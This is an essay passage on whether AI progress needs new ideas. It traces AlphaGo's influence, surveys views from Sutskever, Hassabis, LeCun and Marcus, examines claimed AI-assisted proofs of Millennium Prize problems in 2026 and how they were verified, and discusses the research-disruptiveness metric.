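Most of AlphaGo's parts were fairly standard. Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search since 2006, a backgammon program had learned by playing itself in the early 1990s, and two research groups had trained neural networks to predict experts' Go moves in 2014. DeepMind's main additions were a value network that judged Go positions well and a search that combined it with the policy network. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the program contained little that was new, but the combination was new and worked far better than any version with a part missing.

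DeepMind has reused the combination. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a program that proves formal mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It pairs a language model with the search and reinforcement learning of AlphaZero. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve, which uses a similar approach to search for better computer code, found a new way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks.

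Hassabis also presents AlphaFold 2 as a consequence of AlphaGo's success, though the connection is looser. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. It learned mainly from known protein structures, without self-play or tree search, and its network relies heavily on attention, so technically it draws more on the Transformer than on AlphaGo.

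Language models use only part of AlphaGo's approach. They are trained with reinforcement learning, but Sutskever said in 2025 that value functions, which AlphaGo's value network computes, did not play a prominent role. In the simplest form of training, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem and learns nothing until someone grades the answer. A value function could indicate after a thousand steps that an approach was failing. Patel replied that DeepSeek, in its paper on R1, had found such judgements hard to learn because lines of reasoning vary so widely. Sutskever still expected value functions to become useful, though he thought a model could learn the same things more slowly without one. If so, reasoning models did not need one of AlphaGo's central components. A consultant quoted by ITPro calls AlphaGo an "important precursor" of large language models, which seems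 about right.

Hassabis thinks that AlphaGo's methods are not enough for AGI. A general system would also need to understand the physical world, connect different subjects and use specialised programs such as AlphaFold. It would need a higher kind of creativity too. AlphaGo's move 37 was a new strategy within a game that people had invented, whereas "true original invention" would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. He proposes combining AlphaGo's search and planning with the model of the world that he says Google's Gemini is building. He runs the laboratory that makes Gemini, so his forecast also describes his own research programme.

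### Does the field need new ideas?

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. In the first, people tried many things and looked for interesting results. After GPT-3 and the research on scaling, companies knew that more data and computing power would produce a better model, so scaling became a low-risk investment. He thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", because data is finite and another hundredfold increase in scale would make models different without transforming everything.

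His main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing their training tasks with the published tests in mind.

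The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the same rate for at least half a year after the interview. This is evidence against an imminent stall, but Sutskever did not predict one. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Higher benchmark scores would not refute him either, since he thinks companies train for the benchmarks. Better evidence against his view would be a model that learned a skill in one field and then did well in a very different one with little further training.

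Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more specific idea of what is missing. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes systems that learn how the world works largely by observation, predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. Hassabis wants something similar but expects to build it partly on Gemini, while LeCun doubts that language models are the right foundation.

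Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that larger neural networks would not be enough and that they should be combined with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than its predecessors, contrary to what the title suggested. His recommendation has held up better, since AlphaGo had already combined neural networks with a hand-designed search, and the most striking results of 2026 come from language models working with a proof checker that follows strict logical rules.

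The opposing view is that steady engineering can go a long way. Anthropic's account of mostly incremental research and Epoch's estimate of how much scale contributes both suggest this. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also seems to support this view. OpenAI says some 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on it. They wrote 130 billion tokens, worth about $22 million at retail prices according to an estimate by Zvi Mowshowitz that *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites. However, OpenAI used an unreleased model, and outsiders can't rule out that its training involved a new idea.

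That uncertainty is part of a wider problem, which is that AI companies don't always publish their methods. Google published the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI released o1 without describing its training method in any detail. Even Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI until a few months before the release, said only that o1 was "ostensibly" trained in the way he described. He also has ideas about how models could learn more as people do, but says he can't discuss them freely. A discovery as important as the Transformer might now reach the public as an unexplained improvement in a product.

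Secrecy probably delays recognition of a breakthrough more than it prevents it. DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. An idea that every leading company had adopted would be hard to hide for long, because staff change jobs and rivals experiment. Still, outsiders know least about the last year or two. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget" and suspect that benchmark curves can't answer this.

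### Mathematics in 2026

The best candidates for a milestone of AlphaGo's size come from mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*.

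Larger claims followed in the autumn, including four about the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before this year.

| Claim | Announced | Verification as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes equations with an external force | 8 September | Lean proof public, but it differs from the written proof |
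| OpenAI: existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Proof withheld when announced, pending review by five physicists |
| Alpöge with Claude: Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Independent checks of statement and proof passed; readable explanation incomplete |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster with AI: Navier–Stokes equations without an external force | 20 November | No outside check reported in late November |

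Most of these claims depend on Lean, a language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof that a computer checks step by step. Lean checks only the proof, so a person still has to check that the statement being proved matches the problem people care about.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can, and released a written proof and a Lean version. The proof uses a smooth external force on the fluid. Two of the four statements in Clay's formulation allow such a force, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved exactly those two. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI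 model had found, if it held up.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the written proof and the Lean proof do not match. In one lemma, the written proof needs four extra derivatives to control a quantity and the Lean proof needs five. Elsewhere the two reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers say that Lean has not checked the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has stronger support than the written proof.

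In early October, OpenAI also released 706 results at once. About 42% of the main results in the collection have Lean versions, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). People have to check the others, and they can't work through hundreds of manuscripts quickly.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had much stronger checks. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any size stays as close as possible to a known estimate. Alpöge released a Lean proof of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that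 Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

People don't yet understand the proof nearly as well. Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic have since cut it to about 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation that still has gaps, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Clay's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). In December the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

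Alpöge's other result of 20 November, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, is stronger than OpenAI's because it removes the external force from the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released. A related result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, is easier to assess because it has a readable proof and a Lean version. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists it as the most "digested" of the three November results and the Riemann proof as the least.

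The Riemann proof is a milestone comparable to AlphaGo's victory. It settled a famous challenge named long in advance, and came earlier than many expected. Understanding AI reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

The credit is less clear than it was in Seoul, where AlphaGo chose every move itself. Alpöge chose the general approach and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alessandro Masullo's rival proof, written without AI, came out the same day. If it were correct, AI would not have been needed to solve the problem. Several people have since used AI to find possible flaws in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*.

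It is unclear whether these results are breakthroughs, and no company has described a new AI method behind them. They seem to combine known parts in a new way, as AlphaGo did: stronger reasoning models, many agents working in parallel and automatic proof checking. Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that one mathematician compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result with Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997. Deep Blue was a great milestone, but few later AI systems outside games used its methods.

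The proofs could still contain breakthroughs in mathematics. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge started from a version of the problem already proved in a simpler setting, finite fields. From what experts can tell so far, the proof extends that version using a great deal of existing theory (Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*). Tao similarly described an earlier Euler result by Alpöge and Buckmaster as pushing a promising human approach further (Tao (2026)). People had already posed all these questions, often decades before, so none of the results meets Hassabis's standard of inventing something as worthy of study as Go.

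### Is research in general becoming less disruptive?

A much wider body of evidence suggests that new ideas have become less common throughout science. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They measured whether later work cited a paper instead of the older work it had built on:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

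A paper's score is the number of later papers that cite it but not its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the number that cite either. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite both and 10 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 30)/100, or 0.3. A score of 1 means the paper completely displaced its references, and −1 means every later paper cites both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90%.

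Missing data may explain much of the fall. If a database has lost the references of the paper in the example, B and R both become zero. All 90 papers that cite it now count towards F, and the score rises from 0.3 to 1. *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (Holst et al., 2024) found that records without references made up a shrinking share of the data over time, which would lower the average score even if research didn't change. Most of the documents behind these records did have references. The decline also appeared when the researchers assigned citations at random but left the faulty records in place. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they exclude or adjust for these records, and the dispute continues.

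Neither side's results are much evidence about recent AI. The main analysis covers papers only up to 2010, before AlexNet, so the decline can't include the Transformer or AlphaGo. An average is also the wrong measure of how often breakthroughs happen. Park and his colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. If the same is true of AI, the typical paper has become less original, but important new ideas arrive about as often as before.

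Extending the measure to the present would create new problems, though missing references would probably matter less because recent AI papers are online with their reference lists. Long reference lists lower a paper's score, since a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of the works on them. Also, a method that a company never publishes has no citations to count.
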